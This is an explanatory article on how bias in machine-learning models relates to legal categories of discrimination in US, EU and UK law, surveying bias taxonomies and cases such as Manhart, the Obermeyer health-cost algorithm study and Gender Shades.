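# Bias in machine learning outcomes and the legal categories of discrimination

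## What bias means in statistics and what discrimination means in law

Machine learning builds prediction rules, called models, from records of past cases. To predict whether a loan applicant will repay, a bank can give a program thousands of old loans with their outcomes and let it find the pattern, instead of writing the rule by hand. Employers use such models to sort job applications, landlords to screen tenants, and public bodies to select benefit claims for closer checks.

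Researchers and journalists have found many models that produce worse results for women, ethnic minorities or other groups that discrimination law protects. People usually call this "bias". Whether it is also unlawful discrimination depends on who is using the model, for what decision, in which country and with what justification, and little of that is visible in the model's output.

### From loan records to a lending decision

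A bank that builds a tool to screen personal loan applications first has to choose a target variable, the outcome that the model will predict. The bank wants creditworthy borrowers, but no database records creditworthiness directly. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in the *Introduction* to their textbook on fairness and machine learning, point out that lenders invented "creditworthiness" to solve a business problem, and that it is not a property people simply have or lack. The bank therefore chooses something it can record, such as whether a borrower fell 90 days behind within two years. If it chose profit per customer instead, the model would rank some applicants differently.

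Next the bank collects its old loans and gives each one a label, which is the recorded value of the target variable (1 for a default, 0 for a loan in good order). It has no labels for applicants it turned away. Sargeant and Magnusson (2024) warn in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* that the records may also be out of date or come from another country. The pattern in them may then not fit current applicants.

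The inputs include income, existing debts, postcode and perhaps the make of the applicant's phone. Some have a plausible connection with repayment, and others merely correlate with something. Sargeant and Magnusson's example is hair length, which in many cultures is a good guide to a person's sex but has no believable effect on default. Postcodes are harder to judge because their relevance depends on the decision. A postcode gives a flood insurer real information about terrain and past flooding, but in a university application it probably works as a proxy, an input that stands in for a trait such as race.

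In training, the program adjusts its weights until its predictions fit the labels as closely as possible. The result is a function that turns an applicant's inputs *x* into an estimated probability of default, p̂(*x*). The estimation error is the difference between this estimate and the true probability, p(*x*). The bank cannot observe this error for any individual because it never learns the true probability.

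To turn the estimated default probability p̂(*x*) into a decision, the bank sets a threshold τ and approves the applicant if p̂(*x*) ≤ τ. Suppose a repaid loan earns the bank *g* and a default costs it *l*. Lending pays on average when (1 − p̂)*g* ≥ p̂*l*, which rearranges to p̂ ≤ *g*/(*g* + *l*). With a gain of £100 and a loss of £900, the bank should approve applicants whose estimated default risk is at most 10%.

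Finally, the bank uses the tool on new applicants, and its staff follow the score or override it. An applicant whom the bank refuses builds up no repayment record with it, so the next version of the model is trained only on the borrowers the bank accepted.

### Three senses of "bias"

To a statistician, an estimate is biased if its average value differs from the true value. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan give the example of a retailer whose delivery estimates are consistently a few hours too early. This definition doesn't involve race or sex. The loan tool would be biased in this sense if it predicted a default rate of 12% for applicants whose actual default rate is 8%.

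In everyday speech, bias more often means prejudice. Economists call one version of this taste-based discrimination, in which the decision-maker acts as if he had a preference against a group and gives up profit to avoid dealing with it. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, distinguish it from statistical discrimination, in which the decision-maker has no such preference and uses group membership because it helps him predict. In a lending model, Sargeant and Magnusson place prejudice in the gains and losses that the lender attaches to each decision, so that one group might face a threshold of 5% while everyone else faces 10%. Statistical discrimination enters through the prediction p̂.

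The third sense is an unequal outcome between groups, which is what most writing about "AI bias" means by the term. In their textbook, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe a 2016 investigation of Amazon's free same-day delivery, which was available only in certain neighbourhoods. In many American cities, the share of white people whose address qualified was more than double the share of Black people. Amazon replied that it had looked at cost and efficiency, and that race was not a factor. Barocas and colleagues remark that there would have been no similar outcry if the system had favoured ZIP codes ending in an odd digit. We therefore cannot judge from the size of a gap whether it is objectionable. In the Amazon case, the objection rests on the history of racial segregation in American cities.

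A model can be biased in one of these senses and not in the others, and none of them determines whether its use is unlawful discrimination. A pension case shows why. The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power required its female employees to pay 14.84% more into the pension fund than comparable men, because mortality tables and its own experience showed that women live a few years longer on average. Both sides accepted this difference, but the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978) that the charge was unlawful sex discrimination. Many women do not outlive the average man, and those women took home less pay without drawing a pension for longer in return. The Court wrote that even "a true generalization about the class is an insufficient reason" for treating an individual in this way.

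Suppose the Department had ignored sex and used a faulty table that overstated every employee's lifespan by three years. Its estimates would be statistically biased, and everyone would overpay. But the error would not give any employee a discrimination claim, because it would affect men and women equally.

The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view of insurance. An EU directive had allowed member states to permit different premiums for men and women where accurate actuarial data supported them. The court struck out this exception in *Test-Achats*, with effect from 21 December 2012 (EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, *CJEU*, 2011). A case note in the German Law Journal, *ECJ Finally Paves the Way for Unisex Premiums and Benefits in Insurance*, interprets the judgment as treating such premiums as direct discrimination that nothing can justify. But the law does sometimes allow accurate predictions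 about groups. For example, British financial firms may use age to price risk under a specific exemption.

Leaving out a trait such as sex does not solve the problem either. In *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, Hardt and Recht (2021) imagine an employer who can perfectly forecast how many hours each applicant will work over the next five years, and who hires everyone above a cut-off. The rule does not mention sex, yet it disadvantages anyone likely to take the parental leave that the employer offers.

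### What a discrimination claim needs

The details vary by country and type of claim, but a claimant generally needs a protected trait, a regulated field, worse treatment or a worse effect, and a link between the trait and that treatment or effect. Legislatures have protected different traits in different fields. *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law*, another chapter of the textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, lists the main American statutes. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2023) does the same for the EU directives.

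| Law | Field | Protected traits |
|---|---|---|
| US: Title VII of the Civil Rights Act (1964) | Employment | Race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, pregnancy |
| US: Fair Housing Act (1968) | Sale, rental, advertising and financing of housing | Race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, disability, familial status |
| US: Equal Credit Opportunity Act (1974) | Credit | Race, sex, age, national origin, marital status and receipt of public assistance, among others |
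| US: Americans with Disabilities Act (1990) | Employment, public services, public accommodation | Disability |
| EU equality directives | Employment | Racial or ethnic origin, sex, religion or belief, disability, age, sexual orientation |
| EU equality directives | Goods and services | Racial or ethnic origin, sex |
| UK: Equality Act (2010) | Employment, housing, services, public functions | Race, sex, sexual orientation, gender reassignment, age, disability, religion or belief, pregnancy or maternity, marriage or civil partnership (with exceptions in some fields) |

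If either the trait or the field is missing, the claim fails, however unfair the model may be. Sargeant and Magnusson describe a lender that turns down an applicant for owning an Android phone instead of an iPhone. The phone may say something about income and very little about whether this particular person will repay. British law does not forbid the practice as such, since income, poverty and spending habits are not protected characteristics. (If Android owners in the bank's market came disproportionately from one ethnic group, a claim of indirect discrimination might be open to them.)

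Discrimination law also covers only some fields, as advertising on Facebook shows. The platform let advertisers exclude users by "ethnic affinity", and private plaintiffs and the US housing department took action. *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions* (Xiang and Raji, 2019) reports that those actions covered only advertisements for housing, jobs and credit. Facebook restricted demographic targeting for those advertisements but still allowed the same technique for other products.

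In a discrimination claim involving a model, the causal link is often the hardest part to prove. British courts hold that a correlation is not enough to establish it, though they assess causation more flexibly than a statistician would. The cause and effect that must be linked depend on the category of claim.

### Two pairs of legal categories

Lawyers in the United States and Europe divide discrimination roughly into treating a person worse because of a protected trait and applying neutral rules that have unequal effects.

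In American law, disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait, and it usually requires proof of intent. In EU and British law, direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably on grounds of a protected trait. It does not require a bad motive, and the law allows few justifications for it. A lender that marks down every applicant over 60 because of their age is a simple example of either, unless an exemption applies.

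Computer scientists often equate disparate treatment in American law with direct discrimination in European law. Weerts and colleagues object that direct discrimination reaches further, because it requires no intent to discriminate. This is right, although "intent" in American law does not have to mean hostility. In *Manhart*, the Supreme Court ruled against a pension plan because its formula openly used sex, even though it accepted that conscientious managers might well have thought the plan lawful. The two categories differ mainly when the rule does not explicitly use the trait. An American claimant must then usually show that somebody meant to discriminate, while in Europe it can be enough that the criterion is inseparable from the trait, as pregnancy is from sex.

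The second pair concerns rules that apply to everyone. In American law, disparate impact is a neutral practice that harms a protected group disproportionately without adequate justification. In the EU and Britain, indirect discrimination is a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and is not a proportionate means to a legitimate aim. The EU's Court of Justice classed a police force's minimum height of 1.70 metres as indirect discrimination because it excluded far more women than men.

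Both categories start from effects and let the defendant offer a justification. But the tests for that justification differ, and American claimants rely heavily on statistical evidence, while European courts often decide from context. The American category is also less secure in law. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that writes the credit rules, removed disparate impact from its regulation, effective 21 July. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) cautions that courts may not agree with the agency's reading. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that two organisations sued over the rule on 29 October. The bank with the loan tool therefore cannot be sure whether an unintended and unjustified racial gap in its approvals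 breaks federal credit law.

The choice of legal category can affect whether a claim succeeds. Most scholars who connect fairness measures with the law have worked with disparate impact and indirect discrimination. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) points out that this puts claimants at a disadvantage, because whoever deploys the model can escape liability with a proportionate justification. A claim of direct discrimination leaves far less room for justification. Proxies make it difficult to choose between the categories, since a model can closely track a protected trait without receiving it as an input.

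### Legal words in technical papers

Computer scientists and lawyers do not always mean the same thing by these terms. Xiang and Raji found machine learning papers that use "disparate impact" for any difference in outcomes between subgroups. By that definition, a lender that approves 60% of men and 55% of women has produced disparate impact. In an American court, the gap would only be the start of the argument. The lender could defend it on business grounds, and the claimant could respond by identifying a less discriminatory way to meet the same business need.

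Xiang and Raji also object to the term "disparate treatment", which technical authors often use for any model that takes a protected trait as an input. They doubt that the term fits the non-human parts of a system at all, because an algorithm has no intentions. This seems to go too far, since a mortality table has no intentions either, and in *Manhart* it was enough that people chose to charge men and women differently. Their objection is stronger where developers use the trait to check a model for unequal results, or where including it leaves nobody worse off.

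"Discrimination" is also used loosely. *Bias and Discrimination in AI* (2021) criticizes technical researchers, with some reason, for using "bias" and "discrimination" as equivalents, but it gives income and education as examples of legally protected characteristics. Neither is on the British list or in the EU equality directives, and none of the American statutes in the table protects either as such.

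## The main taxonomies of bias and what each one sorts by

Researchers and standards bodies have divided bias into types to make the word more precise. Most of their taxonomies sort biases by origin, such as society, the data, the program or its users. A few sort by the resulting harm, or by the route from a protected trait to a decision. A developer mostly needs to know the origin, because any repair has to start there, while a court asks what the defendant did and whether the defendant can justify it.

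A simple hiring model is useful for comparing the schemes. Suppose an employer trains it on old job applications and managers' scores for them. The managers scored women lower than equally qualified men. The employer doesn't give the model the applicants' sex, but other details in the applications predict it well enough for the model to learn to score women lower too, so it recommends fewer women.

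### Sorting by origin

Friedman and Nissenbaum's *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), an early taxonomy, sorts bias by its origin. Pre-existing bias comes from institutions and attitudes older than the system, and technical bias comes from technical constraints and design choices. Emergent bias appears only once people use the system, for instance because the users differ from the ones the designers had in mind. These classes are easy to apply but coarse. "Pre-existing" covers both a prejudiced score and an accurate record of an unequal society, which may need different fixes.

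Barocas and Selbst (2014), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, approach the subject as a question of American employment law. They go through the steps of data mining, the search for patterns in large datasets, and identify five ways in which it can disadvantage a protected group:

- The employer chooses a target variable that disfavours the group.
- The training data represent the group poorly or contain prejudiced labels.
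- The selected features, meaning the model's inputs, describe the group too crudely to tell its members apart.
- Useful inputs also act as proxies for the protected trait.
- The employer uses data mining to hide deliberate discrimination, which Barocas and Selbst call masking.

Masking differs from the others because it depends on the employer's intention. An employer could mask discrimination by choosing a convenient target variable or a skewed dataset, and the resulting model might be identical to one that a careless employer built in good faith.

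A finer division by stage comes from Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle*. Their 2021 revision has seven sources of harm:

- historical bias, where even accurate data describe a world that leads the model to do harm;
- representation bias, where the data contain too few examples of some group;
- measurement bias, where inputs or labels are poor substitutes for what the designer cares about;
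- aggregation bias, where one model covers groups that need different ones;
- learning bias, where choices made in training widen the gaps in performance;
- evaluation bias, where the test data do not resemble the people the model will judge;
- deployment bias, where people use the model for something other than its intended purpose.

Suresh and Guttag motivate the scheme with two imaginary models that both perform badly for women. A medical researcher finds that her model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. She adds more records of women who had heart attacks, and the model improves. A colleague has trained a model to rate applicants for laboratory jobs, using scores that people assigned. He also adds many more women to his data, but nothing changes, because the new scores are skewed in the same way. Calling both datasets "biased" would hide why more data helps in one case and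 not the other.

### Longer lists and standards documents

*A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (Mehrabi, Morstatter and colleagues, 2019) collects 23 biases from earlier work and places them on a loop between data, algorithm and user, because a model's decisions affect the data that developers later use to retrain it. The survey is useful as a glossary, but its entries differ in kind. Funding bias, for example, means slanting research results to please a sponsor, while Simpson's paradox is a problem in interpreting data. It appeared in graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, where women had a lower overall admission rate than men because more of them applied to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. Within departments, women did as well as men or slightly better.

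The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a broader scheme in its Special Publication 1270, *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev et al., 2022). The scheme sorts about fifty named biases into three categories. Systemic bias comes from the rules and norms of institutions and does not require conscious prejudice. Statistical and computational bias comes from unrepresentative samples and other systematic errors in data and algorithms. Human bias comes from the mental shortcuts of the people who build, manage or use a system. Schwartz and colleagues wanted to correct what they saw as an excessive focus on datasets and algorithms, so they sort by what is biased rather than by when the problem arises. All three kinds can occur throughout a project.

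The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published the technical report ISO/IEC TR 24027 in 2021. It divides the sources of bias into human cognitive bias, data bias and bias that engineering decisions introduce. Unlike the NIST scheme, it has no separate main class for institutions.

The table lines the schemes up by stage. The fit is approximate, especially for the NIST categories, and masking can occur anywhere.

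| Scheme | Society before the model | Data and labels | Building and testing | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman and Nissenbaum | Pre-existing | Pre-existing | Technical | Emergent |
| Barocas and Selbst | – | Target variable, training data | Feature selection, proxies | – |
| Suresh and Guttag | Historical | Representation, measurement | Aggregation, learning, evaluation | Deployment |
| Mehrabi and colleagues (examples) | Historical | Sampling, measurement | Algorithmic, evaluation | User interaction, emergent |
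| Schwartz and colleagues (NIST) | Systemic | All three kinds | Mainly statistical and human | Mainly human |
| ISO/IEC TR 24027 | Human cognitive | Data | Engineering decisions | Human cognitive |

### One hiring model, several classifications

Friedman and Nissenbaum would classify the hiring model's bias as pre-existing, since the managers' attitudes are older than the software. Barocas and Selbst would put it mainly under training data, though the employer also chose a doubtful target variable by treating a manager's score as a measure of merit. The model also relies on proxies, because it detects sex through other details.

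Suresh and Guttag classify scores of this sort as measurement bias, because a manager's opinion is a flawed measure of an applicant's ability. They would call it historical bias if the scores were accurate but women were less well prepared because they had received less training in the past. They suggest measuring or labelling more carefully to address measurement bias, and think that deliberately over-sampling or under-sampling parts of the population may help with historical bias.

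The boundary is less clear in the survey by Mehrabi and colleagues. They define historical bias as bias already in the world, which could include the managers' prejudice, but the scores also fit their definition of measurement bias. The model fits all three NIST categories because the managers' judgement is human bias, the company's tolerance of it is systemic bias, and the faulty label is statistical bias. Under ISO/IEC TR 24027, the model involves human cognitive bias and data bias.

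These answers are compatible because the schemes describe different stages of one causal chain. But a statement such as "the model has historical bias" means little unless the speaker says whose definition applies. A routine accuracy test would not settle whether the model is biased. Barocas points out in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate* that models trained on "tainted examples" appear to perform well because the tainted labels are used as the correct answers in the test.

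### Harms of allocation and harms of representation

In 2017 Barocas, Crawford, Shapiro and Wallach proposed classifying bias by the type of harm it causes, and many later writers adopted this approach. An allocative harm occurs when a system withholds an opportunity or resource, such as a job or a loan, from a person or group. A representational harm occurs when a system stigmatises or stereotypes a group, whether or not anyone loses a resource.

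In the first version of their framework, Suresh and Guttag illustrate the difference with a search engine that shows advertisements about criminal records more often when people search for African American names. If lenders saw these advertisements and refused Black applicants as a result, the harm would be allocative. Even if no lender saw them, the advertisements would perpetuate a racial stereotype.

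Classifying bias by the harm it causes is separate from classifying it by origin, so one source can produce more than one kind of harm. In 2018, women made up 5% of the chief executives of Fortune 500 companies. An image search for "CEO" that reflected this figure would be accurate but could still reinforce the idea that executives are men. A hiring model trained on the same records could deny women jobs.

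*Towards a Responsible AI Development Lifecycle* (2022) also separates harm that a system does to users from harm that users do to each other. Job applicants don't fit easily into this division, because the user of a hiring model is the employer.

Most mathematical definitions of fairness concern classification and decisions, so they address allocative harms, as Suresh and Guttag note. Discrimination statutes on jobs, credit and housing have much the same focus. The hiring model is therefore the easier case for both computer scientists and lawyers.

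### "Explainable" discrimination and legal justification

Besides 23 types of bias, Mehrabi and colleagues list six types of discrimination: direct, indirect, systemic, statistical, explainable and unexplainable. These types overlap, because direct and indirect discrimination are legal categories, statistical discrimination is a term from economics, and any of them might be "explainable" in the survey's sense.

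They call discrimination explainable when some other attribute accounts for the difference between groups. Their example is a widely used dataset in which men earn more than women on average, partly because the women work fewer hours per week. They argue that equalising average incomes without regard to hours would be reverse discrimination against men, and conclude that explainable discrimination is legal and unexplainable discrimination is illegal.

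Explaining a gap does not by itself justify it in law. An explanation identifies a variable that accounts for the gap, whereas a justification gives an acceptable reason for using that variable. In indirect discrimination, the explanatory variable is often the rule that the claimant is challenging. A German department store restricted part-time workers' access to its pension scheme, and women lost out because they worked fewer hours. In *Bilka-Kaufhaus* (1986), the EU's Court of Justice held that the employer had to justify the exclusion objectively if it affected far more women than men. An employer can easily justify paying people for the hours they work, but needs a further argument to deny them a pension because they work part-time.

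Explaining a disparity may not provide a defense against a claim of direct discrimination or disparate treatment. In *Manhart*, the employer lost even though women's longer average lifespan fully explained their higher pension contributions.

In the hiring model, the size of the unexplained gap depends on the choice of explanatory variable. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, all equally qualified, and the managers would have given high scores to 50 of the men and 30 of the women. The model recommends exactly those 80 people, so the selection rates are 50% for men and 30% for women, an impact ratio of 0.6. If an analyst compares only men and women with the same score, the gap disappears, because the model recommends everyone with a high score and nobody else. All 20 percentage points count as "explainable" by the scores, although prejudice produced them, and the calculation would give the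 same result if the scores were fair.

An unexplained gap is not necessarily unlawful either. It may reflect chance or a legitimate factor that the analyst did not record. Schwartz and colleagues note that American courts have used tests of statistical significance to check whether chance could account for a disparity. The label "unexplainable" also does not establish whether the law covers the decision. Mehrabi and colleagues' distinction can help an investigator decide where to look, but it does not determine whether a gap is legal.

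### Why the source does not settle the legal category

A classification designed for legal purposes would have to sort cases by how the decision uses a protected trait. Lam (2024), in *A Systems Thinking Approach to Algorithmic Fairness*, attempts this with causal graphs, in which an arrow means that one thing affects another. If an arrow runs straight from the trait to the decision and the effect counts against a disadvantaged group, Lam calls this overt discrimination and equates it with disparate treatment or direct discrimination. In covert discrimination, the trait affects an underlying quality such as job qualifications, which affects recorded data such as education and experience, which in turn affect the decision. Lam says such a path could support a claim of disparate impact or indirect discrimination.

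This is closer to the legal distinction than any sorting by origin. But the graph does not show why the employer built the model that way, and in American law intent can turn a formally neutral rule into disparate treatment. Lam also accepts that people disagree about whether the data are biased. Whether an arrow that raises a disadvantaged group's chances represents a fair correction or reverse discrimination depends on that belief, and the graph alone does not show which it is.

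The managers' prejudiced scores can lead to several legal categories:

- If the employer knows nothing of the prejudice and withholds sex from the model, the natural claim is disparate impact in the United States and indirect discrimination in Europe. The employer can try to justify the model.
- If the employer includes sex as an input and the model marks women down for it, the claim becomes disparate treatment or direct discrimination.
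- If the employer knows about the prejudice and chooses the old scores in order to keep women out, this is masking. An American claimant who could prove it would have a case of disparate treatment, even if the software were identical to that of the innocent employer.
- In Europe, the claim might be direct discrimination without any such motive if the model had learned to penalise something inseparable from sex.
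- If the managers had been prejudiced against graduates of a particular university instead of women, there might be no claim at all.

Different sources of bias can also lead to the same legal category. A model that performs badly for women because its training records include too few of them may lead to a disparate impact claim, and so may a model trained on prejudiced labels. Barocas and Selbst consider disparate impact the best legal hope for most people harmed by data mining, because those people can seldom prove intent. They also warn that such a claim may fail, since an employer can defend a practice that predicts job outcomes, and data mining is designed to find predictive patterns.

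A program used at St George's Hospital in London is a real counterpart to the hiring model. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, the program reproduced staff assessments of medical school applicants with 90% to 95% fidelity. The staff's decisions had been racist and sexist, so the program was "merely reflecting that already in the system". The reviewer thinks this phrase should alarm anyone who worries about the line between disparate treatment and disparate impact. An applicant rejected by prejudiced staff has suffered disparate treatment, but under American law, an applicant rejected by a program that faithfully copies those staff might have to rely on disparate impact, unless the program used race or sex directly or someone adopted it in order to discriminate.

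## How bias enters through data

The program at St George's took its bias from the staff decisions it copied. But training data can also skew a model when nobody was prejudiced, and even when every record is accurate.

### Historical bias

Historical bias occurs when data accurately describe an unequal world. Suppose a bank lends to two groups, and employers long kept the second group out of better-paid jobs. Its members have smaller savings, so a broken car or a lost job more often leads to a missed payment. Their true default rate is 12%, compared with 8% in the first group. The bank's records are accurate, and so are the predictions of a model trained on them, but the model will still refuse a larger share of applicants from the second group. Collecting more records would show the same difference.

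Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool is a well-known but less clear case. In *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, Dastin (2018) reported for Reuters that the company had been working on it since 2014. The tool gave candidates one to five stars. The team built 500 models for particular jobs and locations, and taught them to recognise some 50,000 terms from past applicants' CVs, which covered ten years and came mostly from men.

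By 2015 Amazon had realised that the tool did not rate candidates for technical jobs neutrally. It marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon made the tool neutral to the particular terms it had found, but the tool could still have sorted candidates unfairly in other ways. The company disbanded the team by early 2017.

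A shortage of women in the records doesn't fully explain this. Suppose 900 men and 100 women applied, and the company hired 10% of each. A model trained to predict who gets hired would give the word "women's" no weight. A model that looks for CVs resembling those of past hires would count the word against a candidate, because 90 of the 100 people hired were men. Goodman describes Amazon's tool as the second kind of model in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, an article for the American Civil Liberties Union. Dastin does not specify what the tool was trained to predict. If managers had also turned down women they should have hired, the records were inaccurate as well as unbalanced.

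The evidence about Amazon's recruiting tool is thin, too. Dastin relied on five anonymous sources and gave no selection rates. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. The tool also often recommended unqualified people, so it was poor at identifying suitable men as well. Amazon had already abandoned it when the story appeared, so outside auditors had little to test.

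Historical bias usually leads to a claim of disparate impact or indirect discrimination, but a model that penalises the word "women's" comes close to direct discrimination against women.

### Label bias

Label bias occurs when the recorded label is a skewed stand-in for what matters. If *Y*\* is the true outcome and *Y* the label, then

*Y* = *Y*\* + ε, where E[ε | group A] ≠ E[ε | group B].

Here ε is the error in the label, and E[ε | group A] is its average in group A. If the errors averaged zero in both groups, they would cancel out in a large dataset. When the average differs between groups, the model learns that difference as if it were a real difference between the groups.

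Suppose a hospital uses spending on patients as the label for how much care they need, and patients in two groups each need care worth $10,000 a year on average. Group A receives all the care it needs, so the label's average error is zero. Everyone in group B goes without $2,000 of needed care, so spending on them averages $8,000 and the label's average error is −$2,000. If the hospital offers extra help to patients with predicted spending of at least $9,000, a patient in group A qualifies by needing $9,000 of care, while one in group B must need $11,000. As with the hiring model, this can happen even if the group is not an input.

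*More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2022) defines a dataset as having label bias if its labels are correct more often for one group than for another. This definition misses some cases of bias. If managers wrongly fail 10% of women and wrongly pass 10% of men, the labels are correct for 90% of each group, yet every error favours men. The average error does reveal the bias, since it is −0.1 for women and +0.1 for men if a wrongful fail counts as −1 and a wrongful pass as +1.

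Li and colleagues describe three sources of label bias. An organisation may record something different from what it cares about, such as spending instead of need. It may try to record the right thing with an instrument that works less well for some people. Or it may rely on human judgement. In several collections of tweets labelled for offensive language, the people labelling them were more likely to mark tweets in African American English as offensive. Li and colleagues also stress that nobody can detect label bias from the data alone, because it depends on what the label was supposed to measure.

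### Health costs as a measure of health needs

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a real system with the flaw in the hospital example. American health systems used it to select patients with complex illnesses for programmes offering extra nursing and appointments. The system predicted a patient's health costs from the previous year's insurance claims, without using race as an input. The researchers obtained its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, and compared them with the patients' costs, diagnoses and laboratory results.

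The scores badly understated how sick Black patients were relative to white patients. At the 97th percentile, the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. The scores looked fair when judged by costs. Among the 5% of patients with the highest predicted risk, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. Costs and health gave different results because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The researchers suggest that poverty made it harder for some to reach a doctor, and that distrust and doctors' own attitudes also contributed.

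The study's headline figures, 17.7% and 46.5%, are the Black share of all automatically selected patients, not the proportion of Black patients who received help. The actual share was 17.7%. The higher figure comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until patients at the margin were equally ill. A working model would probably not reach 46.5%. When the researchers trained new models on their own data, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

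Doctors could enrol patients who scored below the automatic cut-off, but they corrected little of the skew. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black; the share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. A new label that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758, with the same inputs and training method.

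Testing the model's accuracy against costs would have missed the problem, for the reason Barocas gives about tainted examples. In the hospital example, a model that predicts $8,000 for group B predicts spending exactly but underestimates need by $2,000. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) discusses the same problem in criminal justice, where models predict rearrest as a stand-in for reoffending. A model can predict rearrest well and reoffending badly if the gap between the two is not random, for instance because police watch some neighbourhoods more closely.

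Finding label bias therefore requires a second measure of the outcome, such as the laboratory results in the hospital study, or at least careful examination of the label. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models*, written for medical use, includes a question about whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. Developers can ask this before training a model.

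Label bias usually falls under disparate impact or indirect discrimination, because the organisation applies the same scoring formula to everyone and need not have intended the skew.

### Under-representation

A group is under-represented when the training data contain too few of its members for the model to learn how the inputs relate to the outcome for them. Training minimises the total error over all records, so a group that supplies 2% of the records has little influence on the trained model. If the inputs relate to the outcome differently for that group, the model will mostly fit the relationship that holds for everyone else.

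*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. In two existing test collections, 79.6% and 86.2% of the people had lighter skin, so the researchers assembled photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and labelled them by sex and skin type.

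| Product (2017) | Error, all faces | Darker-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |

Most of this gap does not appear in the overall error rates. Because the African photographs were generally of lower quality, Buolamwini and Gebru also looked at South Africa alone, where the images were good and skin types varied. Microsoft's product made no errors there on men or lighter-skinned women, but it misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women.

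These results describe products from 2017. By August 2018 all three companies had released new versions. The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups had fallen to 1.5 percentage points for Microsoft, 3.6 for Face++ and 16.7 for IBM in a repeat of the test. Amazon's product, which the first test had not covered, had an error rate of 31.4% for darker-skinned women.

Similar problems occur in face recognition, which checks whether two photographs show the same person. In 2019 NIST found that most of the algorithms it tested worked better for some demographic groups than for others. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that differences remained in the September 2026 results. There has been more progress in estimating age from a face, where Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic,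 accuracy gains* describes shrinking gaps among the newest programs.

FAS's *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine wrongful arrests in the United States linked to mistaken face recognition matches by March 2026. It also reports that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which used face recognition to look for shoplifters, had more false matches in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities. Federal regulators barred the company from using the technology in its stores for five years.

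Under-representation is a less certain cause of the gaps in *Gender Shades*. The companies did not disclose their training data, and the skewed datasets Buolamwini and Gebru examined were test sets. Cameras may also contribute, since their default settings often suit lighter skin. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* notes that failures to match two photographs of the same person depend strongly on image quality.

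### What more data can repair

In Suresh and Guttag's two imaginary cases, more records helped the heart-attack model but not the one trained on skewed scores. A formula for the error explains why. Suppose a bank estimates a group's average default rate from *n* past loans. The expected squared error of the estimate is

*b*² + σ²/*n*,

where *b* is the average error in the group's labels and σ² measures how much the labels vary from person to person. With correct labels, *b* is zero and only the second term matters. If the true default rate is 10%, an estimate from 100 loans is typically off by about 3 percentage points, and one from 10,000 loans by about 0.3.

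With label bias, the first term remains no matter how many records the bank collects. Statisticians call such an estimate inconsistent because it does not approach the true value as the data grow. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) shows that linear regression, a standard prediction method, gives inconsistent estimates when errors in the label are not independent of the true outcome and the inputs. In the hospital example, adding a million patients from group B would make the estimate of $8,000 very precise without removing the bias.

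Li and colleagues found in simulations and on real data that collecting more examples can worsen bias if the labels are skewed. This can happen when the labels are accurate for group A but too low for group B. A model with few records from group B mostly applies what it has learned from group A, but as records from group B accumulate, it learns to score that group's members lower. Li and colleagues also found that gaps in measured performance can lead developers to help the wrong group.

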